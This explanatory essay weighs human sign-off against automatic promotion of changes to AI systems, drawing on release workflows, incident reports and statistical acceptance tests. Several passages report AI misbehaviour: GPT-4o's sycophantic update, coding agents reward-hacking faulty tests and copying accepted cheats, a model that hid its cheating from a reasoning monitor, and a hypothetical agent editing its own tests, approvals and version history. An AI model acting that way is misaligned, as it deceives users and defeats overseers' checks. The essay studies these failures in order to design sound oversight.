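# Human sign-off before AI system changes go live: when passing tests should be enough, and what approval requires

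## What it means to promote a change to an AI system

The owners of an AI system in regular use keep rewriting its instructions, retraining its model on newer data, connecting other databases or repairing the surrounding code. Software engineers call replacing the old version with the new one *promotion*. The new version is tested first, and most of the tests run unattended. If it passes, some organisations use *automatic promotion*, in which software puts the new version into use at once and no person decides on that particular change. Others have a named person review the new version and approve or reject it.

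Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant that answers customers' questions about orders and can issue small refunds. It has been misstating the returns policy, so the team rewrites the returns part of the prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation) and retrains the model on recent conversations. Together these make up one *change*, a term that covers any alteration to the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), the prompts, the tools, the data sources or the code around the model. The new version is a *candidate* until it replaces the one in use.

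### From proposal to shared code

A developer on the team, or a *coding agent* (an AI system that writes, tests and submits code changes with little human direction), opens a *pull request*, a proposed code change that can be checked and reviewed before it joins the team's shared code. For the assistant, the pull request contains the new prompt and the revised training script, but it may well not contain the new model. Databricks, which sells a data and machine-learning platform, advises customers in most situations to move code rather than finished models towards production, and to retrain the model there. Under that arrangement, a reviewer approves the pull request before the model that will talk to customers has been trained.

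Opening the pull request starts the tests. In the Databricks workflow, unit tests run first. Each checks a small piece of the code, and a change that fails one is rejected. Integration tests then run the whole process, from data preparation through training to the model's answers, in a staging environment that resembles the real one. Because training is expensive, Databricks allows these runs to use a small part of the data or fewer rounds of training. A *required check* is a test run that must succeed before the change can join the shared code. *Branch protection* is the group of settings that makes a code platform block changes that haven't passed the required checks and received the required approvals.

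A colleague usually reads the change as well. Both the reading and the tests apply to a *revision*, one exact, identifiable state of the code or model. If the author edits the prompt after the review, the result is a new revision that nobody has reviewed.

The next step is the *merge*, which adds the change to the shared code. In some set-ups, merging also puts the change into use for customers, while in others the change waits for a later step. In the Databricks workflow, an engineer next creates a release branch, a line of the code set aside for production. Creating this branch triggers the update of the production jobs, though Databricks does not label it an approval.

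### The challenger and the champion

The production jobs train the model on production data and test it on examples held out from training. They store the trained model as a numbered version in a model registry, a catalogue that links each version to the run that produced it. The version then goes through checks on format, compliance, and performance on selected slices of the data. In Databricks' scheme, a version that passes can take the label "Challenger", while the version in use is the "Champion".

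Teams can promote the challenger directly at this point, but the usual advice is to compare it with the champion first. An offline comparison runs both models on the same held-out data. An online comparison uses real customers, either in an A/B test, which splits them between the two models and compares results, or in a gradual rollout. A challenger that does better takes over the champion label. Databricks words this requirement as both "at least as well" and "better", and a team has to pick one because a routine retraining can easily end in a tie. If there is no champion yet, teams compare the challenger with a simple business rule or a fixed threshold.

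In MLflow, the open-source registry software that Databricks extends, programs can load a model by its label instead of its version number, so promotion only requires moving the label to another version. Databricks describes this whole path as fully automated and says teams can add manual approval.

*Rollback*, returning to the previous version after a bad promotion, works the same way. The registry keeps the older versions, and someone moves the label back. But the team released the support assistant's prompt with the code and its model through the registry. Unless the team ties the two together, the new prompt can go live with the old model, or a rollback of the model can leave the new prompt in place. Rollback also doesn't reverse refunds the assistant has already paid.

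### Three places to decide

A person could have stopped the assistant's change at the merge, at the release to the first customers, or at the expansion to all customers. People say "approved" at each of these points but mean different things by it.

Approval to merge a change into shared code is mostly about the code itself. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) studied about nine million reviewed changes at Google, where a developer may merge a change once a reviewer marks it "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). One reviewer is usually enough, and the median change is 24 lines. An early employee told the researchers that Google had introduced review chiefly to make developers write code that other developers could understand. Such an approval is useful, but it is hardly a judgement that the change should go to customers now.

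At release, approval usually attaches to a model version, and its consequences can be much larger. AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* describes how this works in the model registry of SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service. A new version starts with the status "PendingManualApproval". With AWS's project templates, changing the status to "Approved" starts deployment, and changing an approved version to "Rejected" deploys the latest version that is still approved, so editing a status field can cause a rollback. Code can also set the status based on an evaluation result, so an "Approved" model may have had no human review.

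An *approval* is the record of acceptance that a release tool stores and counts, whether or not a person made the decision. A *sign-off* is a decision to allow a particular change to be promoted, made by a person with the authority to refuse. A person can also produce an approval by *rubber-stamping*, which means approving without an examination that could have led to refusal. The stored record will look the same as one produced by a sign-off.

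The decision to widen a release rests on different evidence, because by then some customers have used the system. Databricks' *MLflow 3 deployment jobs* outlines a process in which an approver reviews the evaluation results and accepts the model before any customer has used it. The job then deploys the model to 1 percent, then to 10 percent, collects measurements, and either continues to 100 percent or rolls back. This later decision has much better evidence behind it, but it may be made by a numerical threshold alone. An organisation could just as well have its approver make it. Martin Fowler, in *Continuous Delivery* (2013), describes a retailer that opened a new online system to its employees, then to invited premium customers and finally to everybody, which leaves two natural points at which someone could stop the release.

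Some changes never go through a merge, so a team that signs off only at the merge never approves them. Databricks, for example, supports retraining on a schedule or whenever monitoring shows that the incoming data has shifted. Retraining produces a new model from unchanged code, so there is no pull request to review. A supplier may also update a model that the assistant depends on. The Australian government's *Statement 35*, part of its AI standard for public agencies, requires phased roll-out and change management. The government says this typically includes approvals, a recorded reason for each update, and an understanding of automatic model updates, including options to disable them.

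### Continuous delivery and continuous deployment

Software engineers had names for the two release policies long before today's AI systems. Under *continuous deployment*, every version that passes the automated tests goes to users. Under *continuous delivery*, every passing version is ready to go, and a person chooses when to release it. Jez Humble, who wrote the standard book on continuous delivery with Dave Farley, explained the choice of name on the website Continuous Delivery (2010). He pointed out that deployment does not imply release, because a team can install every new build on an internal test site that customers never see. He considered a team to be practising continuous delivery if it could switch immediately to continuous deployment.

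In continuous delivery, as Humble describes it, the human decision to release is a business decision rather than a check on quality. By the time anyone makes that decision, the team has run its entire test suite, demonstrated the new feature to customers and checked capacity and security, and any remaining reasons for holding back "must be business reasons". Humble's examples include software tied to hardware that has to change at the same time, and packaged software, whose maker may not want many released versions in circulation. Fowler similarly says that businesses often prefer a slower rate of deployment.

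So the person who releases the version is deciding only when it goes live. Someone who signs off the change to the support assistant must also be able to say that the candidate should not go live, even though it passed every test. A company can have fully working continuous delivery, with a human releasing every version, and still have nobody making that judgment.

### Where the second person came from

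The expectation that someone other than the author should examine a change predates both policies. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described a procedure used at IBM. A team of about four (a moderator, a designer, a programmer and a tester) inspected a program's design and later its code. Each member studied the material alone, and then the team met for no more than two hours at a time, looking only for errors. Repairs came afterwards, and the moderator, preferably someone from an unrelated project, made sure every error was fixed. If the repairs changed more than five percent of the material, the team inspected all of it again.

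Fagan also wanted each stage of a project to end at a checkpoint with clearly defined exit criteria, because a checkpoint without them is "too negotiable to be useful for process control". In a program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna, inspections caught 82 percent of the errors found up to six months into use, and testing caught the rest. These results come from only one program, written by two programmers.

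Fagan's procedure took some 90 to 100 person-hours per inspection in systems programming, and lighter forms of review replaced it. Sadowski and colleagues trace the shift from inspection meetings through patches on mailing lists to dedicated review tools and the pull request. Fagan's inspectors read the code before the machine tests ran, whereas a reviewer at Google sees the results of automatic checks next to the change.

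Reviewers also seem to find fewer errors than people suppose. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bird and Bacchelli's study at Microsoft, found that finding defects is still the main reason for review, but that reviews are less about defects than expected. In the Google survey, all 44 respondents agreed that review is valuable, and two said the comments on their latest change had found a bug. Tests presumably now catch many of the errors that reviewers once looked for, which raises the question of what purpose a reviewer serves once the tests have passed.

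Accounting has a rule called *separation of duties*, under which whoever makes a change may not be the only one to approve it. A bookkeeper who can both enter and authorise a payment can steal and then hide the theft, so firms give the two powers to different people. This works even if the second person is no cleverer than the first. Databricks customers can apply the rule to models through a policy that prevents a model's owner from approving its deployment.

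### A pass makes a candidate eligible

The rule examined here draws on both traditions. A candidate becomes *eligible* when it passes the tests required before a person considers it, and a person then decides whether to promote it. Failing a test can keep a candidate out of use, but passing is not enough to put it into use, because tests cover only what someone thought to include in them.

*SFA-Bench White Paper v1.0* (Neal, 2026) explicitly states the rule for cases where an AI system proposes the improvements. The central requirement is that the system proposing a change must not also control the judge, the conditions of the evaluation, the ratification (Neal's word for sign-off) or the lineage record, which tracks which version came from which. The process also includes pre-registration (fixing the terms of a test before running it), rollback, and circuit breakers that can halt the process.

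Suppose a coding agent wrote the new prompt for the shop's assistant. If the agent could also edit the test questions, it could remove the ones about returns. If it could set the approval status, it could promote its own work. If it could rewrite the version history, nobody could later trace where the wrong answers began. The agent could do all this without ill will, because its task counts as finished when the tests pass.

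SFA-Bench is a proposal by a single author, Neal, who expressly disclaims proof of alignment or of general AI safety. It states the rule clearly, but whether the rule works is a separate question. Its wording also combines two separable requirements, that the judge be independent and that the judge be human. Developers of self-improving agents have built loops in which a separate, fixed model compares each new version with its parent and accepts or rejects it. Such a loop can keep the proposer away from the judge without involving a person. Defenders of human sign-off therefore have to show what a person adds when the judge is already independent.

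## What a passing test shows and what it leaves open

A pass shows that a candidate met certain conditions on certain cases. Whether the shop's new assistant should replace the old one depends on how it will treat customers from tomorrow on, and many of them will ask something that is not in the test set. The argument that a pass should only make a candidate eligible starts from this difference. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs as follows:

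1. A team is justified in promoting a candidate only if it has good reason to expect the candidate to do well in use, and only if somebody can answer for the decision.
2. A pass can fall short of a good reason. The tests may omit something that matters, the candidate may be the luckiest of many, or the process that produced it may have fitted it to the tests.
3. A test cannot answer for a decision.
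4. A pass alone therefore does not justify promotion.

This conclusion requires only that the team add something to the pass, which could be another test. Better testing can address some of the reasons a pass is not enough, but not all of them. Better statistics can remove nearly all of the problem of luck, and tests that the candidate's maker cannot see remove a good part of the fitting to the test. Extra tests reduce the omissions, although nobody can tell whether any remain, and no improvement to a test can make it answerable for the result.

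### What the tests omit

The most careful measurement of what tests miss comes from code review. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study by Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush. They showed people who maintain the software code that AI agents had written for it and that had passed automated tests.

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, each with tests that a solution has to pass. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests covering 95 of the tasks. Two were from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest. Five models wrote the code, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet from mid-2024 and the newest Claude 4.5 Sonnet from late 2025.

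Maintainers disagree with one another and with their own past decisions, so METR needed a baseline. It mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without telling the maintainers where any pull request came from. The maintainers accepted 68 percent of the human patches. METR then expressed each model's acceptance rate as a percentage of that figure, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted would score 50.

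After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the same models' test pass rates, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the pull requests that passed. The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. It hardly changed when METR counted a patch as good if the maintainer thought it was more than 80 percent of the way to being acceptable.

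The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not solve the problem or had bugs, some broke other code, and some were poorly written, either too wordy or inconsistent with the project's standards. With newer Anthropic models, the reasons mostly shifted from the serious ones towards the lighter ones. Only some of these rejections matter for promotion. Customers of the online shop would notice if a fix didn't work, and some of the patches that passed the tests did not solve the problem. They wouldn't notice wordy code, though the next developer would.

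METR acknowledges that it studied only part of one benchmark, with one agent set-up. The maintainers worked without their normal automatic checks, although METR told them that the patches had passed tests. Some may also have recognised the human patches from their project's history. The agents had a single attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and thinks that better prompting might well solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old, so 24 points is not a sound estimate for a current model. The study does show that a patch can pass a respectable set of tests and still fail to fix the problem.

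Tests that check whether a function returns the right answer cannot show some other properties, such as whether the function has become faster. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, collected 1,262 attempts by coding agents to speed up open-source software and re-ran 30 that projects had merged. Eighteen delivered the claimed speed-up, three improved speed by less than the agent had claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed how the software behaved on inputs that no test covered. These results count against reviewers as well as tests, since the projects had accepted all 30 changes. In one case the paper describes, two maintainers looked at a claimed 85-fold speed-up and merged it after 1.1 hours, and neither reported measuring it again.

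Tests can pass incomplete work, and they can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified with 731 public tasks. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. Some have tests thin enough to pass an incomplete solution, while others reject correct work because their tests require details missing from the instructions. Experienced engineers found thin tests to be the most common fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, and an AI-assisted review found the same in 4.1 percent. OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. If a widely used public benchmark has this many faults, a team's own test set probably has some too.

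A team can add requirements beyond the score, such as safety checks and permissions. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) model these separately from the score in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of agents that update themselves from experience. They write that a locally successful update has "evidence of usefulness, not permission for broader reuse". They also point out that satisfying the controls shows only that an update complies with the controls in place at that moment, which may leave out something users need.

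### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows and receives frequent small updates to help it recognise new kinds of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company released an update that crashed the Windows machines that loaded it. CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update was configuration data and contained no AI model, but it is relevant here because it had passed a test. A program called the Content Validator checked such updates before release, and it approved this one.

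CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of input fields. The definition file for this type of update listed 21, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every earlier update of the type had a wildcard in the last field, which accepts any value, so the software never looked for the missing value. One of the two updates of 19 July had a specific criterion there instead. The software tried to read a twenty-first value, read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. The validator had checked the update against the definition file, which also had 21 fields, and passed it.

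CrowdStrike had tested this type of update with 12 automated test cases, chosen to represent normal use, and a stress test in March. Four earlier updates of the same type had worked. None of this showed what would happen without the wildcard, because the test cases and the earlier updates used it too. CrowdStrike lists the March testing, the earlier successes and "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator" as reasons the July updates went out.

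Requiring a person to approve the update might not have stopped it. A reviewer with the same evidence would have seen a valid file and four earlier updates that had caused no problems. To stop the update, the reviewer would have had to notice that it was the first to use the last field, and then doubt that anyone had tested that field. A good reviewer might have done so. The remedies that CrowdStrike lists are mostly technical. They include checking the number of fields when building the software, testing each field with a specific value, testing every update separately, and releasing updates to small groups first. Customers also gained control over where and when they take an update. The list does not include having a person at CrowdStrike approve each update. The case is strong evidence that a passing test can show little, but much weaker evidence that sign-off would solve the problem.

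### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The other case did involve a human decision. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Expert testers also talked with the model in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. None of the evaluations OpenAI used for deployment measured sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing the risk for a while.

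OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and a vague unease, and it chose the numbers. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It later described the launch as "the wrong call".

This is direct evidence that the tests omitted something. OpenAI could have written a test for sycophancy, and it has since said that it is adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. The update also combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check, an effect that testing each change separately would not have found.

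The case partly supports human sign-off, because people noticed something that the metrics had missed. But those with authority to refuse the launch went by the metrics instead, so having a human decision did not help. OpenAI responded by promising to approve model behaviour explicitly for each launch, and to block a launch on qualitative signals even when the A/B results look good. The second promise seems to me the more important one for any team to copy, because an approver who always follows the metrics adds nothing to them.

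### The luckiest of twenty

Suppose a coding agent writes 20 new prompts for the shop's assistant, and none is better than the current one. Each has a 5 percent chance of passing the test anyway. If the results are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 percent, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64 percent. With 100 such prompts, it is above 99 percent.

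The same thing happens with scores. Suppose each of the 20 candidates has a true success rate of 60 percent and is tested on 500 tasks. Their scores will vary by chance around 60 percent, with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best candidate will score around 64 percent, and the team will see a four-point improvement that does not exist. In practice, the candidates usually face the same 500 tasks and find many of the same ones hard, so their scores are correlated and the false improvement is somewhat smaller.

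False passes are still a problem when some of the candidates are good. If two of the 20 are real improvements and the test detects a real improvement 80 percent of the time, the team can expect 1.6 true passes and 0.9 false ones, so more than a third of the passes would be false.

A person reading the winning prompt would struggle to tell that it won by luck, since a lucky prompt reads like any other. Further testing catches this fairly well. If the team runs only the winner again, on 500 fresh tasks, its expected score drops back to 60 percent. If the second test also has a 5 percent false-pass rate, a worthless winner passes it one time in 20. This requires fresh tasks, which cost money, and a record of how many candidates the team tried, which can be a large number because coding agents make candidates easy to produce.

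### PACE: an acceptance test based on betting

Some agents run in a continuous loop, proposing a change to their own prompt, scoring it on a small test set, and keeping it if the score rises. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this to p-hacking, in which a researcher tests many hypotheses on the same data and reports whichever look significant. An agent that accepts every change that scores higher by chance keeps rewriting itself without getting better. *PACE* replaces the rule of keeping any change that raises the score with a stricter test.

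The current version and the candidate answer the same questions. PACE ignores questions that both get right or both get wrong, because these don't help tell the two apart. It counts a win when only the candidate is right and a loss when only the current version is right. A candidate that is no better than the current version should win at most half of these disagreements.

PACE then treats the disagreements as a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of it on the candidate each time, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the stake reaches 20, the agent adopts the candidate at once. If the questions run out first, the agent rejects it. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5 to the power of 8 is about 25.6. If the candidate loses once early, it needs ten wins.

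The threshold of 20 comes from the accepted error rate of 5 percent, or one in 20. When the candidate is no better than the current version, the bets are at best fair and the expected stake never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20. A team using PACE can therefore check the result after every question and stop whenever it likes, which with an ordinary significance test would push the error rate above its stated level.

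ZayxShawn tried PACE on small Qwen2.5 models solving school mathematics problems, using 40 questions to decide which changes to adopt and 120 fresh ones to check those decisions. In one set-up, the prompt contained a harmful instruction, and deleting it would bring a large improvement. Agents that kept every change that raised the score adopted three or more per run, and 30 to 42 percent of those brought no real gain. Agents using PACE adopted only the one real improvement. In another set-up, no large gain was available and the models' answers varied at random. Agents that kept every change that raised the score adopted 13 to 21 per run, at least 72 percent of them false improvements, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. Agents using PACE adopted almost nothing. A simpler paired test with a fixed number of questions did about as well in these comparisons, which suggests that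 much of the benefit comes from using any proper test.

The guarantee is narrower than these results. It covers each candidate separately, as ZayxShawn says. If twenty worthless candidates each have a 5 percent chance of passing, the guarantee still permits the same 64 percent chance as before that at least one passes. It also does not cover what an agent may learn from the test questions and use in its next proposal.

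PACE can also miss real improvements. A candidate that wins 60 percent of its disagreements with the current version is better, but at this bet size its stake typically shrinks by about 3 percent per disagreement, because breaking even requires winning about 63 percent. When the available gain in the mathematics experiment was 18 points, PACE secured 14. A pass also covers only the questions in the set. If none of them is about returns from abroad, PACE cannot detect that the assistant gets those wrong.

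### The Two-Gate rule

PACE adds up wins and losses, so it could accept a prompt that fixes many answers about returns but breaks a smaller number about delivery. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the two effects separately. A *harness* is everything around a fixed model that an agent can rewrite, including prompts, tools and code. The paper's rule has one gate for tasks the current agent fails and another for tasks it passes.

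Every answer receives a reward between 0 and 1. Let Z be the share of tasks on which the current agent fails. Let L be the amount that the candidate adds to the overall average reward through those failed tasks. Let D be the average size of the change in expected reward, up or down, on tasks that used to go well. The overall gain is then at least

L − (1 − Z) × D

because in the worst case every change on the successful tasks is for the worse. Suppose the shop's assistant fails on 20 percent of questions and a candidate repairs half of those, so that L is 0.10. If its results on the other 80 percent shift by 0.05 on average, the loss is at most 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.04. The shop gains at least 0.06.

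A real team has only estimates of these quantities, so the Two-Gate rule sets a minimum for L and a maximum for D, and requires the gain to stay positive after allowing for error in each estimate. With a minimum of 0.10, a maximum of 0.05 and a possible error of 0.02 in each of the three estimates, the gain after allowing for error is 0.10 − 0.02 − 0.82 × 0.07, or about 0.023, so the candidate passes. With a smaller test set and possible errors of 0.04, it is 0.10 − 0.04 − 0.84 × 0.09, or about −0.016, so the same candidate fails with the same scores.

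Under the theory's assumptions, the chance of adopting a candidate that brings no gain stays below a limit set in advance. Unlike PACE's guarantee, this one covers a whole series of updates, provided that the error limits for the separate steps add up to no more than the limit for the series and that the team refreshes its reference data after each adoption. The guarantee requires more evidence as the agent approaches a perfect score, because the remaining gains become smaller. Cai and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of test runs must grow at least in inverse proportion to the remaining shortfall, so halving the shortfall at least doubles the minimum number of runs.

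Their own experiment illustrates how strict such a rule can be. Agents produced 288 modifications to a system that solves data-science coding problems. On separate audit tasks, between 26 and 39 percent of the modifications appeared to meet the target, depending on how the agents had generated them. The validation rule accepted two. Repeated runs later showed that one of the rejected modifications raised the average reward on the audit tasks by at least 0.055. The original evidence had put its contribution on failed tasks at 0.146, but the lower bound was 0.038, below the 0.05 that the rule required.

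The guarantee covers only the reward. If the reward does not capture what customers care about, the team has proof of improvement in the wrong quantity. Cai and colleagues can extend the guarantee to what customers care about only where someone can bound how far the reward differs from it. An average can also hide failures that fall on one group. An average change of 0.05 on the successful tasks could mean complete failure on one in 20 of them, which might be every question from customers who write in Polish. An extension of the theory protects groups, but it needs enough data about them. The basic result also assumes that customers keep asking the same mix of questions, and a better assistant may change what they ask.

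### Candidates fitted to the test

A model can be fitted to a test without anyone being dishonest. The GPT-4o update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests included ratings of the same kind among their measures. A model trained to earn users' approval should do well in a test that measures that approval, whatever else has changed in the model, though OpenAI does not draw this connection. The remedy is to judge a candidate by something that was not used to produce it.

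Coding agents can also cheat without touching the judge, which Neal's separation of proposer and judge is meant to protect. If an agent can read the tests, it can write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 experiments with about 20,000 agent sessions to study how such cheating begins and spreads. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. They were instructed not to work around the tests and to report any task they could not complete, so any agent that passed had broken the rules.

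Agents based on the model used in most of the experiments cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone. In teams whose instructions included a sentence saying that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Vaid traced the difference to that sentence. Among lone agents who read it, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. These two groups differed in other ways too, but the low rate among lone agents without the sentence supports the same reading. This is a concern for automatic promotion, which also treats passing as acceptance. Vaid did not test whether agents would be more honest if told that a pass leads only to review, and this would be worth testing.

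Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the shared record, 94 percent also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced the cheating but did not stop it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. The effect continued when agents moved to a new problem within the same conversation, where 70 percent cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent after starting from an empty record. Most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

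When a team releases changes continually, promoting a bad version may also lead later agents to copy its tricks. These agents read the shared code, where they can see how an accepted trick works and that it seems to be allowed. A later correction only partly undoes this. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent.

The experiments are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites other work in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

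Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests that the agents cannot read. This would stop an agent from writing code around the particular cases, but information about the tests would still leak slowly if a team ran them repeatedly and kept what scored well, so the hidden set needs replacing from time to time. Monitoring the agents' reasoning can also become unreliable. Vaid cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor that read a model's reasoning could detect cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and optimised hard, the model kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention.

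### Who answers for the promotion

Even if the shop solved all these problems with broad hidden tests, fresh data and sound statistics, someone would still have to choose the thresholds. In PACE, someone decides that a 5 percent risk of adopting a useless change is acceptable. In the Two-Gate rule, someone decides how much disruption to customers who are now well served is acceptable in order to help those who are not. For the shop, this might mean accepting a few more wrong delivery dates in exchange for correct advice about returns. An evaluation can measure that trade-off, but whether the shop should make it depends on what it owes its customers. If one of them loses money, a person has to explain the choice and put things right.

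After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". Builders of self-modifying agents sometimes leave this responsibility with a person too. Cai and colleagues mention MOSS, a system that several of them helped to build. It tests changes to its own source code against failures that occurred in use, and still requires the user's approval before deployment.

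Answerability supports sign-off less than its defenders may want, because it does not require someone to decide on each change. A manager who chose the tests, set the thresholds and decided that a pass would be enough can answer for every change that goes live under that rule, without having looked at any of them. Answerability does rule out arrangements in which nobody made that choice and everyone can point to the passing test when something goes wrong. To show that someone must decide on each change, defenders have to argue that changes differ from one another in ways the manager could not have foreseen when setting the rule.

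## The case for promoting passing changes automatically

Defenders of automatic promotion can accept that tests miss things. They argue that a person approving changes that have already passed a good set of tests will catch too few bad ones to justify the delay, and that the delay causes failures of its own. If they are right, the online shop would serve its customers better by releasing every passing version of its assistant immediately and withdrawing it quickly when something goes wrong. The oldest evidence for their argument comes from ordinary software, where researchers have compared organisations that approve changes in different ways.

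### Approval by outside boards

Many large organisations send proposed changes to a change advisory board, a group from outside the team that decides what may go live. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme at Google Cloud, has studied whether this makes releases safer. Its early results appeared in the 2018 book *Accelerate* by Nicole Forsgren, Gene Kim and Jez Humble, quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*. In survey data from 2014 to 2017, organisations with outside approval took longer to put finished changes into use, released less often and recovered more slowly from failures. Outside approval did not correlate with the share of changes that failed.

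In the *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report*, Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle again found no evidence that a more formal approval process was associated with fewer failures. They also found support for the hypothesis that extra approvals lead teams to release larger batches less often, and that larger batches do more damage when they go wrong.

All of this evidence comes from surveys. Respondents described how their organisation approved changes and how its releases went, and the researchers looked for statistical links between the answers. The 2019 report draws on six years of work and more than 31,000 professionals, but even a survey that large can't show whether approval practices affect release results or the other way round. Octopus Deploy, which sells release software and is critical of approval boards, mentions that companies sometimes set one up after a series of failed deployments.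 Those boards would be overseeing the least reliable systems, so a board that prevented some failures could still look ineffective in the data.

Other research partly supports the same conclusion. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that sending every change to a board, whatever its risk, had no link to better availability or a lower failure rate, but that effective change management was strongly correlated with availability. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, analysed more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019 and 20,000 incidents caused by changes, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*. Firms with smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates, according to a passage quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *Small frequent releases for risk reduction*. But Regulation Tomorrow,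 a website on financial regulation, reports that firms with longer-established governance arrangements also had higher success rates.

DORA's advice is also milder than its use in this debate suggests. *Streamlining change approval* recommends that a colleague review each change during development, with automated tests in support, and that teams flag high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny. DORA expects the colleague's review to satisfy separation of duties. It objects to boards partly because people so far from a change may not understand what it will do. The finding is therefore evidence against sign-off by a distant committee, but not against sign-off by somebody who knows the shop's assistant well. DORA also leaves it to senior people to weigh speed to market against business risk.

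### Small releases and quick reversal

DORA's point about batch size supports automatic promotion more strongly than its point about boards. The FCA's figures come to roughly two incidents per hundred changes, so suppose that each change has a 2 percent chance of causing a fault and that a team finishes ten changes a day. If an approver meets the team once a week, 50 changes go live together. The expected number of faults is one, the same as if the team had released the changes singly, but the fault is harder to find and remove. The team has to consider 50 changes as possible causes, along with 1,225 pairs of changes that might have interacted. Rolling back the batch also removes the good changes in it.

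A team that releases changes one at a time usually knows which one to undo when something breaks. Google's software engineering book, published on its Abseil site, describes the ideal as having so few changes between releases that troubleshooting is trivial. Gradual rollout reduces the harm further. A bad prompt that reaches 1 percent of the shop's customers for one hour affects 1/2,400 as many customer-hours as one that reaches everybody for a day. An approver would have to be very good at spotting bad prompts to reduce harm as much.

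However, the usual statistics make small releases look better than they are. *State Of Dev Ops Report*, a summary on Martin Fowler's website, gives a failure rate of less than 15 percent for DORA's best teams, which deploy many times a day, and 46 to 60 percent for the weakest. In the example above, the chance that a batch of 50 contains at least one fault is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent, compared with 2 percent for a single change, even though the individual changes are equally good. Where respondents count a whole release as one change, this arithmetic accounts for some of the gap between strong and weak teams.

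Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, describes in *30 to 70 PRs a Day* what happened when its own engineers sped up with coding agents. Incidents rose from a 2024 baseline of about 18.5 a quarter to 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second, while merged pull requests were about 2.5 times their own baseline. Incidents per change therefore fell by about a third at first and then rose to roughly a sixth above the old level. Honeycomb concludes that incidents grow about in line with the volume of change, and it reports real strain on the teams that handle them.

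None of the failures was spectacular, which Honeycomb credits to barriers between components, reviews, feature flags (switches that turn a new function on or off without another release) and tight limits on access. This supports the case for containing failures, but it doesn't test automatic promotion, because people at Honeycomb still review changes, including those its agents write unattended.

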